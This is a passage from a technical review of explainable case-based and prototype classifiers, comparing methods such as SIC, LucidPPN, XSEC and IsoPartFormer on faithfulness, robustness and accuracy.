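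An explanation that people misread or can't follow may still be an accurate account of what the model computed. In tests by Davoodi and colleagues, people correctly guessed fewer than half of ProtoPool's decisions, partly because each of its prototypes can belong to several classes, but the network still added up its scores by the stated rule.

People's failure to notice a wrong prediction doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful either. Suppose a classifier mistakes one kind of tern for another because the two look alike, and it responded to the same features a person would. A faithful explanation would then show two very similar birds, and most people would accept the wrong label. To make the error obvious, the explanation would have to be less accurate about the model's reasons. This may be part of why people believed so many wrong predictions in HIVE, where the alternatives included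 closely related species.

Low ratings for the matches are different because they can count against the meaning claim, which is partly about what people see. If the outline is in the right place and people still see no resemblance between a prototype and the region it matched, they and the network share no visible reason for the match. The meaning claim then fails for that match, but the vote claim is unaffected.

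## Attempts to explain or constrain the similarity measure

Several research groups have tried to answer the objection by explaining or constraining the similarity score. Some calculate how much each pixel or feature contributed to the score. Others limit what the encoder can respond to, which rules out some causes of a high score in advance.

### Tracing a score back to pixels

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, describe a case-based classifier whose similarity scores split exactly into contributions from pixels. SIC compares a whole photograph with a few training images of each class, usually three. To choose them, it sorts the embeddings of the class's training images into clusters and takes the real image nearest to the centre of each. The score for class $c$ is

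$$\mu_c=b+\frac1T\sum_i \mathrm{sim}(h,v_i^c),$$

where $h$ is the new photograph's embedding, the $v_i^c$ are the embeddings of the chosen training images, and $b$ and $T$ are constants.

The encoder consists of B-cos layers, an earlier invention by Moritz Böhle and others. Each unit in such a layer has a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 and computes

$$|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,(\hat w\cdot x).$$

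This is an ordinary weighted sum, scaled down when the input points in a different direction from the weights. SIC uses $B=2$. For any one photograph the scaling factors are fixed, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix $W(x)$, and the network's output is $W(x)\,x$. For a single output, such as a similarity score, $W(x)$ is one row of weights, and pixel $i$ contributes $W(x)_i\,x_i$.

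The same calculation works on the stored training images and can expose a bad match. On one training image for "person", much of the credit goes to two ceiling lights, which Wolf and colleagues suspect the network treats as eyes. On an image for "TV/monitor", some of it goes to the keyboard. Someone who saw only the photographs would assume the network had matched the person and the screen.

Exact contributions can still be hard to read. Wolf and colleagues report this for some of their chest X-rays, where the contributions cover most of the image. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured how well the built-in explanations of B-cos networks overlapped with the target regions. The overlap was between 1.6% and 4.6%, compared with about 11% to 12.5% for a post-hoc heatmap of the same networks. Low overlap doesn't make the contributions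 wrong, because the network may have used scattered pixels, but a doctor would struggle to learn much from them.

### How much an exact sum proves

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies six axioms, and they offer proofs that SIC's explanations satisfy all of them. One of the axioms, completeness, requires the contributions to add up to the output. That is a very weak requirement. Take any function $f$ with a single output, however inscrutable, and for a nonzero input define

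$$W(x)=\frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Then $W(x)\,x=f(x)$, and input $i$ contributes $f(x)\,x_i^2/\|x\|^2$. These contributions add up to $f(x)$, but they just give the largest inputs the most credit. SIC's contributions are more informative because its matrices come from the network's own layers, but both sets of contributions satisfy completeness, so that property can't be used to distinguish them.

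Another axiom, sensitivity, would be more useful. As Wolf and colleagues state it, if changing one input changes the prediction, that input must have a nonzero contribution. Their proof treats $W(x)$ as fixed, although it changes with the input, and without that assumption a single B-cos unit violates the axiom. Let $B=2$, $\hat w=(1,0)$ and $x=(3,4)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is $0.6\times3=1.8$, with contributions of 1.8 and 0. Changing the second input from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, even though that input's contribution is zero both before and after. So a part of a photograph with zero contribution may still affect the score.

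*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. When a method that satisfies completeness and a linearity condition, such as SHAP, is applied to a reasonably flexible model, someone who sees only the method's output may do no better than guessing how the model would respond if a feature changed. The two-input example has the same problem, although the theorem isn't specifically about B-cos networks. The paper recommends deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

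Wolf and colleagues ran such a test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be removed or replaced. In the table below, "correctness" measures whether removing the parts that an explanation rates highly lowers the class probability accordingly. "Contrastivity" measures whether the explanation identifies what distinguishes one class from another. "Completeness" is an average of four practical checks and is unrelated to the completeness axiom. Higher scores are better throughout.

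| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| B-cos network without cases | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| BagNet | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| SIC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

SIC is far better than ProtoPNet on this test. But most of the gain in correctness seems to come from the B-cos encoder, since the same kind of network scores 0.69 with no cases at all. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions and has no cases either, does best on correctness and contrastivity. (It pays for this on real photographs, with 62.3% accuracy on dog breeds against SIC's 83.5%.)

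SIC partly explains the encoder. Its contributions come from the network's own calculation, not from a separate model that imitates it. But the network computes a new $W(x)$ for every photograph, and nobody can predict how a change to the photograph would alter it.

### Turning the vote into a network

A different approach is to explain the vote by the features used to compute the distance. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) do this for k-NN with two classes and an odd k in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. This is difficult because the vote count stays the same under most small changes to the query and then jumps, so it can't be used to tell which feature brought the query close to changing class.

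Their solution rests on a simple fact. With k = 3, the first class to supply two neighbours wins. In general, with $q=(k+1)/2$, class A wins if its $q$-th nearest case is closer than B's $q$-th nearest. So one can replace the vote with comparisons between pairs of cases. For a case $u_i$ from A and a case $u_j$ from B, let

$$z_{ij}=\|x-u_j\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2=(x-m_{ij})\cdot w_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=2(u_i-u_j),$$

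where $m_{ij}$ is the midpoint between the two cases. The squared terms in $x$ cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features, just what one unit of a neural network computes. A positive $z_{ij}$ means that the query is closer to the A case.

In the original four-case example, with the query at (0, 0), the four comparisons are:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| B2 | 3.84 | 3.40 |

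The next layer takes the second-largest number in each row, 2.56 and 3.40. The last layer takes the second-smallest of those, 3.40. This is positive, so the answer is A. If we multiply the first coordinates by 3 as before, the final number becomes $4.84-12.96=-8.12$ and the answer changes to B, as it did in the vote. Bley and colleagues prove that the network and the vote always agree.

The 3.40 comes from comparing A2 with B2, so we can divide it between the coordinates. The second coordinate contributes $+4.84$ because B2 is far from the query in that direction, and the first contributes $-1.44$ because A2 is some distance from the query in the other. The second coordinate is therefore the reason A won, which the row of neighbours doesn't show. This explanation also uses B2, which had no vote.

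The rewriting is exact, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back to the features, is an approximation with adjustable settings. The settings Bley and colleagues recommend for k-NN spread the credit over neighbouring ranks and shift the reference point. In this example they give about 3.54 and −0.98, which no longer add up to 3.40, though the order and signs are the same.

To test the method, Bley and colleagues replaced features in order of claimed importance and recorded how soon the classifier's prediction changed. Their method beat both SHAP and an approach that removes one feature at a time on 9 of 11 datasets. The margin was widest on small medical images, where removing a single pixel almost never changes a vote. They ran SHAP with only ten random orderings of the features, so using more might have narrowed the gap.

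All of this applies only to distances measured on the input features. In a deep case-based classifier, the method would assign credit to the coordinates of the embedding, and knowing that coordinate 417 contributed to the prediction "sparrow" doesn't help. The rewriting would therefore clarify the vote, which was already the clearest part of the classifier, but not the embedding. Relevance propagation can continue backwards through an encoder, as the PRP method does for ProtoPNet, but that adds another approximate explanation on top of the model.

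### Separating colour from shape

A matched pair of birds' heads doesn't show whether colour or shape made the similarity score high. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the part-prototype network into two branches. One receives only a greyscale version of the photograph. The other receives a version shrunk to a coarse grid and processes each cell separately, so it can use colours but can't detect shapes within the grid.

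Each branch produces a map of scores between 0 and 1 for every prototype. LucidPPN multiplies the two maps position by position, takes the highest product for each prototype, and averages these over the parts of the class. In one example, a lazuli bunting gets grey scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for four parts and colour scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72, which average 0.86. A reader can see that shape or texture lowered the last part's score more than colour did.

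This is a restriction on the encoder, and it holds for every photograph. If someone changes a bird's hue but keeps the brightness of each pixel, the grey branch can't respond, because its input is the same. Pach and colleagues made such changes to the bird photographs:

| Network | Original photographs | Changed hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| Grey branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |
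| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |

PIP-Net depended heavily on colour, which nobody could have learned by looking at its matched patches.

The user studies are less encouraging about the display. In the first, 90 online workers saw evidence for two species and guessed which one the model had chosen. Those shown LucidPPN's explanations did significantly better than those shown PIP-Net's. But a third group did about as well as the LucidPPN group with a control network that also matched prototypes to body parts but had no separate colour branch, so the matching probably explains the gain. The models had also classified every photograph correctly, so people could succeed just by recognising the bird.

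The second study was a better test because participants had to know something about why the score was high. Forty people rated how much colour had influenced the model's prediction. From the image patches alone, they did no better than chance. With the numerical scores for the two branches, they did 23% better.

The split isolates only colour. The grey branch still mixes shape, texture and contrast, and compression artefacts would survive the conversion to grey. Pach and colleagues also acknowledge that LucidPPN misplaces highlights, as earlier part-prototype networks do.

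### Named features and smooth encoders

Restrictions of this kind are easier to impose on tables, where each feature already has a name. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a classifier for tasks such as detecting malware and phishing websites. Each of its prototypes has a mask $m_j$, a list of zeros and ones that selects the same group of features for every input. XSEC multiplies the input by the mask, encodes the result, and scores the encoding's distance from the prototype with ProtoPNet's formula.

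If a feature's entry in the mask is exactly 0, that feature cannot affect the prototype's score, whatever the encoder does. But training only pushes the entries towards 0 or 1, so a feature with a tiny entry might still have some effect. The mask also doesn't show how the encoder combines the features in a group. XSEC's explanation adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes, weighted by their scores, so every feature in a group gets the same credit from that group.

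The explanations can still help an analyst. XSEC wrongly flagged one harmless network connection as an attack, and its explanation listed a packet setting of 254, a value more typical of attacks in that dataset. But when Shreekumar and colleagues scrambled the features that each method identified as important, the most predictions changed for a post-hoc method that removes features and measures the effect on the output.

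XSEC also limits how fast embeddings can change. An encoder $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, explain why this matters for classifiers that compare embeddings. Suppose that an embedding is at distance 1 from the nearest prototype of its own class and at distance 2 from the nearest prototype of any other. Moving the embedding by less than 0.5 can't change the answer, because neither distance can change by more than the size of the move. Without a limit on the encoder, this guarantee says nothing about photographs, since an invisible change to the pixels could move the embedding much further. With the limit, a guarantee of radius $\epsilon$ around the embedding becomes one of radius $\epsilon/L$ around the input. If $L$ is 10, the answer is safe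 against any change to the input smaller than 0.05.

This responds directly to the experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues moved a head prototype to a bird's stomach with changes too small to see. It is hard to put into practice because computing the smallest valid $L$ exactly is intractable even for small networks. Khan and colleagues instead add random noise to training inputs and penalise the encoder when its output moves too far, which they say makes the robustness "empirical rather than certified". On handwritten digits, their model kept about 52.9% accuracy under a strong attack that reduced the accuracy of unconstrained models to almost zero. XSEC's results are mixed. On phishing data, the strongest attack changed 52% of XSEC's predictions and 84% of ProtoPNet's, but a simpler attack of the same size changed 47% of XSEC's and 41% of ProtoPNet's.

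Smoothness also doesn't determine what the encoder responds to. The smoothest encoder gives every input the same embedding, which makes it useless. A limit $L$ on how fast the embedding can change doesn't rule out a black box disguised as a vote, either. The class-label encoder described earlier places inputs with different predicted classes $\sqrt2$ apart, so it respects the limit on any collection of inputs in which such pairs are at least $\sqrt2/L$ apart. The encoder would have to blur the classes only near the boundary between them.

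### Removing and swapping parts

Changing the input is the best way to test whether these explanations are right. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) focus on such tests for image classifiers built on vision transformers. They point out that an exact sum "would hold for any linear head" (the ordinary final layer of almost any network), so they check what happens when part of the picture is removed.

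Their own network, IsoPartFormer, divides the object in a photograph into up to six parts. It encodes each part without access to the others, and also encodes each pair of parts together. It then compares these embeddings with prototypes for each class and adds up the results. Other part-based transformers let information from the whole photograph reach every patch before they make any comparisons.

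The table shows results for bird photographs. The third column shows results when Tomczyk and colleagues made each network encode its highlighted regions in isolation, and the fourth shows results after they retrained its last layers to adapt to this. The fifth shows how much of a part's evidence remained after they replaced its pixels with a plain colour. The last shows the rank correlation between each part's supposed contribution and the effect of removing it.

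| Network | Usual accuracy | Regions encoded alone | Retrained | Evidence left | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

(For IsoPartFormer, the first figure comes from a version that lets information pass between parts.)

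These numbers are strong evidence against the location claim in transformer-based prototype networks. When the bird's head is erased, most of the evidence that ProtoPNet had attributed to the head remains. IsoPartFormer's claimed contributions predict the effects of removal very well. It processes each part separately, which helps because a part's contribution then can't include evidence from the others.

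In the swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of an animal or object with the same part from another class and checked which class the new part's score favoured. On the datasets of closely related classes, the score favoured the part's source class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original image's class in at most 0.5%. The other parts' scores hardly changed. An explanation that passes this test supports predictions about new images, whereas a list of pixel contributions may not.

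The rest of the picture can still have a small effect, because the network finds the outlines of the parts using features computed from the whole photograph and weights each part by its share of the object's area. A large transformer also still encodes each part. When the head gets a high score, the reader can be confident that the head produced it, but can't tell whether the crown, the beak or some compression artefact was responsible.

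IsoPartFormer is a case-based classifier only in a loose sense. Its prototypes are vectors adjusted during training, with no projection step that ties them to real patches. It displays similar parts from training images as illustrations, but deleting those images would not change the prediction. XSEC's prototypes are also free vectors, and its explanations show features rather than cases. Among the deep networks in this section, SIC has the best claim to being case-based, because it compares each photograph with the embeddings of particular training images.

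### The price, and whether it concedes the point

The restrictions usually cost some accuracy. The table compares each model with a less restricted one from the same study.

| Model | Data | Less restricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | Dog breeds | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| SIC | Chest X-rays | 79.8% | 79.1% |
| LucidPPN | Birds | 86.6% | 81.5% |
| LucidPPN | Cars | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| XSEC | Phishing websites | 96.1% | 93.9% |
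| IsoPartFormer | Birds | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| IsoPartFormer | Aircraft | 94.6% | 91.5% |

None of these losses is much more than five points, which is tolerable for many purposes. But a small loss can matter when a model is already accurate. XSEC loses about two points on phishing websites, which means it makes nearly 60% more mistakes. The methods' narrow scope is a bigger limitation. XSEC needs features that already have names, LucidPPN can isolate only colour, and IsoPartFormer needs objects that divide into recognisable parts.

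Critics could fairly say that researchers who try to explain the similarity measure have conceded the critics' main point, that a similar case doesn't explain a decision by itself. If it did, nobody would need to explain the similarity. Wolf and colleagues' comparison of earlier models lists ProtoPNet, and another network in which training images vote, as not faithful. They built SIC partly because a row of similar images doesn't show which features mattered. Rudin and colleagues' view that case-based networks don't need attribution tools is hard to maintain when the people who build such networks are designing attribution into them.

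Restricting the similarity measure is a smaller concession than explaining it by attribution. LucidPPN's grey branch ignores hue by design, and in XSEC a feature with a zero in the mask has no effect on a prototype, so no second method is needed to establish either fact. Advocates of inherently interpretable models have asked for this kind of built-in guarantee. Such facts rule out some possible reasons for a score but don't identify the actual one.

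But these methods don't depend on cases. A plain B-cos network also gives exact pixel contributions, as SIC does, and was slightly more accurate on dog breeds, at 85.5%. A classifier with an ordinary final layer could also take a grey photograph, a masked table or an isolated part as input. Advocates of case-based classifiers can use this work to show that an encoder need not be completely opaque, but the transparency comes mostly from the restrictions, not from the comparison with stored examples.
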